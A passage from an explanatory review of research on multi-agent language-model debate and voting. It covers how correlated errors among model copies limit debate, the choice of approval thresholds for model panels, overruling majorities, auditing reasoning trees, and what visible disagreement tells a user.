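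*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that debates among different models with seven or eight billion parameters only occasionally beat debates among copies of the best one. Liu and colleagues found that their training for debate still helps when teams are mixed. A mixed team with no agents trained this way averaged 52.4 per cent accuracy after debate, and teams that included such agents did better. The most accurate team, at 56.9 per cent, combined two differently trained versions of the same base model. A team drawn from two base models, with all its agents trained this way, gained the most from debate, an average of 5.0 points.

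### Keeping differences during the exchange

A designer can also select more varied opening answers for a debate among copies of one model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, drew ten answers to each question from one model, then picked five with as many different conclusions as possible to start a debate among five copies. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79 to 91 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74 to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

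Zhu and colleagues prove that such a selection cannot reduce the chance of success if debates with more distinct first answers are at least as likely to succeed as others. This condition need not hold. Suppose six of the ten answers are correct, two share one mistake and the other two each make a different one. A vote among all ten would choose the correct answer. The most varied set of five contains each of the four distinct answers and one repeat, so at most two of the five are correct. Selecting for variety brings in rare correct answers, but it also gives rare mistakes more influence, and the debaters then have to distinguish the correct answers from the mistakes.

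Debate with a varied start beat a majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons across two models and eight overlapping sets of questions. But on the largest set, the full MMLU collection of academic questions, it did worse than the vote for both models (74.3 against 76.4 per cent for Qwen, and 68.7 against 71.1 for Llama). Debate also used more answers than the vote. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the number of different first answers and the gain from debating was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

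Zhu and colleagues then trained the models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take account of the confidence others stated. The training rewarded correct answers, as well as high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. With this training and a varied start, debate beat the vote in all 16 comparisons. The vote used untrained copies, so some of the gain may come from the extra training alone. However, similar training without the confidence reward gave lower accuracy in 15 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that stated confidence helps.

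Initial variety helps little if the copies all adopt the majority's answer in the first round, as most divided groups did in Batra and colleagues' debates. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar loss of disagreement among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of academic questions, the copies were unanimously wrong 2.4 per cent of the time when they answered separately and 16.4 per cent of the time after a debate.

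One remedy is to control which messages the copies read. The method in *Hear Both Sides* (2026) passes on the answers that differ most from each other and from the majority. This makes the copies more likely to read a correct minority answer, but also more likely to read an unusual wrong one.

### Different evidence

Copies with the same prompt can help one another reason, but they have no facts to exchange. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this formally. Let Y be the correct answer, S the evidence that every copy has, X₁ to X_K the private evidence of each of K copies, and H the full record of their messages. Then

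I(Y; H | S) ≤ I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S)

Here I(Y; H | S) measures how much the messages reduce uncertainty about the answer for an ideal reader who already has the shared evidence. The right-hand side measures the same reduction from the private evidence. If the copies have no private evidence, both sides are zero. Real models are not ideal readers, so a copy may still learn from a debate when another copy points out something it missed in its own prompt.

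Giving copies different documents removes shared evidence as a common cause. In the share-and-absorb model, the majority of nine voters, each with a separate source, was right 89 per cent of the time even without discussion, compared with 69 per cent for anyone relying on a single source.

Discussion matters most when pieces of evidence are informative only in combination. For example, suppose three copies each know the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. A silent vote does no better than guessing, but if the copies share their results, they can work out the answer.

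To test whether copies of a model can pool split evidence, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a hidden profile, a type of task that psychologists use with human groups. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B chose among four candidates. All five saw the same four pieces of evidence, which favoured a wrong candidate. Another six pieces favoured the right candidate, but each copy saw only two of them. The table shows accuracy on 200 such problems.

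| Arrangement | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 92.5 |
| Random choice | 25.0 |
| Debate, with messages taken from other problems | 24.8 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2 |
| Vote among five answers with split evidence | 7.7 |
| Vote among 30 answers with split evidence | 1.0 |

Debate did much better than the vote among 30 answers, which used about as much text. Each copy's evidence favored the wrong candidate, so adding votes only made that candidate more certain to win. But debate still did worse than choosing at random, and far worse than one copy with all the evidence.

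The copies often failed to share what they knew. All five mentioned both of their private pieces of evidence on only 6 per cent of problems. They also reinforced one another's first answers, 79 per cent of which named the wrong candidate. When all five had chosen the wrong candidate, a copy changed its answer only 4 per cent of the time after reading the others' messages, but 63 per cent of the time when the researcher replaced those messages with ones about other problems. The irrelevant messages probably raised accuracy just by moving copies off the wrong answer.

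Copies of DeepSeek-R1-14B, a model that reasons at length before answering, solved none of 50 problems when they debated with the evidence split among them, but a single copy with all the evidence solved all 50. About 94 per cent of the model's text was private reasoning. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may share evidence more reliably.

When all the evidence fits in one prompt, this experiment gives a strong reason to put it there instead of dividing it among copies. Dividing it makes more sense when there is too much for one copy to read, or when copies gather evidence in different places. Even then, the trained model remains a common cause of their errors. If the model misreads a certain kind of contract clause, five copies reading five different contracts may all make the same mistake.

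## Whether a better counting rule can repair correlated votes

Varying the models, prompts or evidence reduces shared errors but rarely removes them. If a designer has measured how a panel's errors coincide, a different way of counting the votes might account for the remaining correlation. The panel could require more than a simple majority, or let a minority overrule the majority if it argues its case well.

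### Choosing how many approvals to require

Li and Hai study panels that screen proposals, such as claims to certify or code to merge. Each model votes to approve or reject, and the panel accepts a proposal if at least k of its n members approve. A higher k lets through fewer bad proposals but blocks more good ones. They measure the performance of a rule by

Loss = (share of good proposals rejected) + κ × (share of bad proposals accepted)

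Here κ is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a bad proposal than to reject a good one. If good and bad proposals are equally common and accepting a bad one does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, κ is 4.

Suppose that five independent models each approve 80 per cent of good proposals and 25 per cent of bad ones.

| Approvals required | Good rejected (%) | Bad accepted (%) | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
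|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 0.161 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 1.6 | 0.278 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 0.1 | 0.673 | 0.676 |

Majority rule is best when κ is 1. When κ is 4, requiring a fourth approval cuts the loss by 31 per cent. These models are independent, so the whole improvement comes from taking into account how much loss each kind of error causes.

Correlation weakens the protection a strict rule gives. In the one-factor model used earlier for the error floor, a correlation of 0.6 between the models' hidden scores on bad proposals raises the chance that all five approve a bad proposal from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

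### Twenty-eight models on four tasks

To test whether allowing for correlation helps in practice, Li and Hai collected votes from 20 openly released models and eight accessed through online services, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models judged 400 solutions to school mathematics problems (half with a planted arithmetic error), 357 short programs (157 with a planted bug) and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and they checked 400 claims against evidence. Each model gave a one-word verdict on every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes.

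The researchers used the odd-numbered items to estimate how often each model approved good and bad proposals, and how strongly each pair's hidden scores were correlated. They then predicted the loss for every possible k and tested the predictions on the even-numbered items.

The median correlation between samples from one model was 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. The correlation between openly released models from different families averaged about 0.6. As before, the correlation between samples can come entirely from differences between questions. A model that answers in one word, without reasoning, tends to repeat its verdict. When five of the models reasoned before checking claims, the estimated correlation between samples of the same model on false claims fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

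The table shows the average loss, multiplied by 100, for five values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

| How the panel set its threshold | Loss |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | 60.25 |
| Chosen for the costs, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Chosen for the costs, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About 82 per cent of the total improvement came from the first change, from majority rule to the threshold chosen by assuming independence. Majority rule does not adjust for how readily the models approve or for the relative weights of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, which were equal at only one of the five values of κ. The threshold adjusted for both, so some of its advantage may come from correcting panels that approved too much or too little.

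The measured correlations could only refine a threshold that was already roughly right. Both methods chose the same k in 59 per cent of cases. The extra gain of 1.73 is small, though unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). The correlations were more useful for predicting how well a panel would do. Predictions that used them explained 96.7 per cent of the variation in loss on the new items, compared with 84.0 per cent for predictions that assumed independence.

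For copies of one model, the choice of threshold hardly mattered. In panels of three samples from the same model, the best method reduced the loss by only 2.0 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent in panels that included different models. If three copies always agree, requiring one, two or three approvals gives the same result. Li and Hai prove that as correlation approaches 1, no rule that uses only the votes of a fixed-size panel can do better than the best use of a single vote.

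Larger panels don't remove the problem either. With κ equal to 1 and the average approval rates and correlations of the openly released models, a panel of unlimited size using the best threshold would still have 68 to 94 per cent of a single model's loss, depending on the task.

All of this requires past cases with known answers. The test items came from the same four collections as the items used for fitting, so the results don't show whether the thresholds would still work on a different mix of proposals. The correlations were also hard to estimate, and the researchers had to adjust 77 per cent of the panels' correlation matrices because the raw estimates were mathematically inconsistent.

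### When unanimity is a warning

A threshold rule assumes that more approvals are always better evidence. That assumption can fail if models err together more on bad proposals than on good ones.

Suppose that nine models each approve 80 per cent of good proposals, independently of one another. Most bad proposals are easy to recognise, and each model independently approves 20 per cent of those. But 5 per cent of bad proposals contain a flaw that the models seldom notice, and each model approves these 95 per cent of the time. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the votes give the following odds:

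| Approvals out of nine | Odds that the proposal is good |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 6 | 59 to 1 |
| 7 | 88 to 1 |
| 8 | 20 to 1 |
| 9 | 4.3 to 1 |

Unanimous approval is about as weak a sign that a proposal is good as a five-to-four vote in favor. Good proposals usually receive one or two mistaken rejections, so when there are none, it is more likely that everyone has missed a hidden flaw. If accepting a bad proposal were ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the panel should accept proposals with six, seven or eight approvals and reject those with five or nine, which no single threshold can do.

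Li and Hai prove a similar result for large panels in their model. If the correlation is higher for bad proposals than for good ones, the best rule either accepts only a middle range of vote shares or rejects everything. But in their data the average correlations were almost equal, at 0.60 for bad proposals and 0.58 for good ones, so the effect may be small for a typical panel. They tested only threshold rules on the real votes, not rules under which unanimity counts against a proposal.

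### Overruling the majority from the debate record

A debate also leaves a record of who changed their mind and why. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used such records to decide when a lone dissenter should overrule two other agents. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions separately and then debated for two rounds. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5 per cent).

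The researchers attribute these cases to correlated errors, but independent voters would produce them too. When three independent voters of competence p split two to one on a yes-or-no question, the dissenter is right with probability 1 − p. For independent voters with a competence of 0.745, the expected rate is therefore 25.5 per cent.

For each split, the researchers recorded 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed their answers and how many times other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight came from GPT-4o, which assessed the arguments without being given the correct answer. The researchers then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on splits with known answers to estimate the probability that the dissenter was right. The system overruled the majority only if this probability exceeded a threshold.

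It did so 48 times, correcting 39 answers and making nine correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. On school mathematics, all 11 of its interventions were correct. Without GPT-4o's assessments, accuracy still rose by 1.43 points overall. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose the answers itself, it corrected 70 answers but made 94 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 1.37 points.

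He and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o tends to miss the same errors as the debaters. It may also have done worse than the classifier because it decided every split vote, while the classifier could keep the majority's answer when its confidence was low.

The gain may be partly an artefact of tuning. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each of six question sets, using the same predictions on which they measured the gain, and they acknowledge the risk of overfitting. The best single threshold for all six sets gave a gain of 1.08 points, but they chose that threshold with hindsight too. They compared the method with the vote after debate, not the first-round vote, so the results don't show that debating and then overruling beats voting without debate.

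### Auditing the point of disagreement

A system can examine the agents' reasoning rather than how they behaved. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use software to split each agent's reasoning into steps and merge steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each branch point, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps before it and the next few steps on each side. The auditor chooses the better-supported branch and continues until it reaches an answer. In one example, it rejected a branch whose headcount included an extra person with no basis in the problem.

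The researchers trained the auditor on problems that had known answers and on which the agents had produced both correct and incorrect branches. The more popular branch was sometimes wrong, so the auditor could not succeed just by following the majority.

Across four multi-agent systems and four question sets, auditing was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting. On school mathematics, when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, auditing found the right answer in 65 per cent of cases, while a model that judged the agents' complete answers found it in only 7 per cent. Auditing also kept 97 per cent of the correct majority answers on these problems.

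Even careful auditing improves accuracy only if there are enough mistakes it can correct. If the majority is right on 84 per cent of questions and auditing loses 2.7 per cent of those correct answers, accuracy falls by 2.3 points. To make up that loss at a recovery rate of 65 per cent, the majority must be wrong and a minority right on at least 3.5 per cent of all questions. This may be why the gain shrank with stronger agents. After an ordinary debate on school mathematics, auditing added 3.7 points for a small Llama model but only 0.4 for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, which was already right about 94 per cent of the time.

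Some of the gain may also come from the auditor's extra training, which had no counterpart in the majority vote. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning, the auditor has little basis for correcting them.

### Letting unsure voters abstain

A panel can also improve its vote by leaving out members who are likely to be wrong. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, analyses voters who first answer a series of practice questions and find out which answers were correct. Each voter then uses this record to calculate the probability that their competence exceeds one half, and votes on the final question only if that probability is high enough.

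For example, suppose that voters begin with no idea of their competence, answer nine practice questions and vote only if they are then at least 80 per cent sure of being better than chance. They need at least six correct answers to qualify. A voter of competence 0.8 qualifies 91 per cent of the time, and a voter of competence 0.4 qualifies 10 per cent of the time. With three of the stronger voters and six of the weaker ones, majority accuracy is 0.585 if everyone votes and 0.828 if unqualified voters abstain, with a coin toss to settle ties.

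Karge proves a lower limit on the accuracy of such a vote. If voter i has competence pᵢ and qualifies with probability vᵢ after t practice questions, the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−[Σ(2pᵢ − 1)vᵢ]² / (2Σ[t(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4]))

The numerator contains the expected lead of correct votes over wrong ones, so the guarantee improves as competent voters participate more. The guarantee is very loose for small groups. For the nine voters in the example, the guaranteed accuracy is only 2.4 per cent, and a group with the same mix of voters would need about 1,100 members to guarantee 95 per cent.

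The theorem assumes that voters' private judgments are independent, so it doesn't cover shared errors. Abstention also helps little among copies with the same prompt, because they are all equally competent. Any difference in their records is due to luck, so excluding the unlucky copies doesn't change the competence of the rest. It would be better for a copy to abstain when it is unsure about the particular question, but when Althoubi weighted votes by signs of confidence, this did not improve a vote among samples from one model.

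### What a split tells the user

Someone who asks several AI systems the same question usually sees their answers without knowing which is correct. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often such a user should expect to see disagreement. Their analysis is purely mathematical and assumes n independent advisers who are each right with probability p on a yes-or-no question. They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers take each side. Writing q for 1 − p, this happens with probability

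1 − pⁿ⁻¹(p + nq) − qⁿ⁻¹(q + np)

The probability that the panel is visibly divided approaches 1 as advisers are added, even though the majority also becomes more reliable. With 20 advisers of competence 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet the panel is visibly divided 61 per cent of the time. A user who took any division as a sign of failure would often distrust a very reliable answer.

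If competence is below 0.8, a visible division eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as advisers are added. This first happens with 14 advisers when competence is 0.7 and with six when it is 0.6. With n advisers of competence p, and q = 1 − p, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly in proportion to pⁿ and the chance of a wrong majority in proportion to [2√(pq)]ⁿ. The two rates are equal when p = 2√(pq), which gives the boundary of p = 0.8. Accuracy keeps improving with more advisers on both sides of this boundary, so it can't be used to decide when to stop adding them.

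The size of the majority still matters. Fourteen advisers of competence 0.7 produce a correct majority 93.8 per cent of the time, but if they split eight to six, the majority is right only 84.5 per cent of the time. Sasahara and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to trust a narrow majority less.

### Errors that every voter shares

The pattern of disagreement cannot show which side is right. Samples with a competence of 0.3 split exactly as often, and by the same margins, as samples with a competence of 0.7. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisers would. If the panel splits unusually rarely, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal competence, that is evidence of dependence. The comparison can reveal that agreement is less informative than it looks, but not whether a particular unanimous answer is wrong.

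A counting rule must give the same answer whenever it receives the same votes. Suppose all the copies of a model answer yes to two questions, and yes is correct for the first but a shared mistake for the second. A rule that accepts unanimous answers gets the second question wrong, and a rule that reverses them gets the first wrong. No change to the threshold or the weights can get both right. Past cases can show how often unanimous answers are wrong, which helps someone decide when to ask for a human check, but nobody can tell from the votes alone which ones are wrong.

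Debate made this problem more common in Batra and colleagues' experiment by increasing how often the copies agreed on a wrong answer. The written reasoning might still contain a visible mistake, but an auditor that looks only where agents diverge will not examine it. To find an error that every voter shares, someone has to check the answer against something other than the votes, for example by running the program or reading the document the answer relies on.
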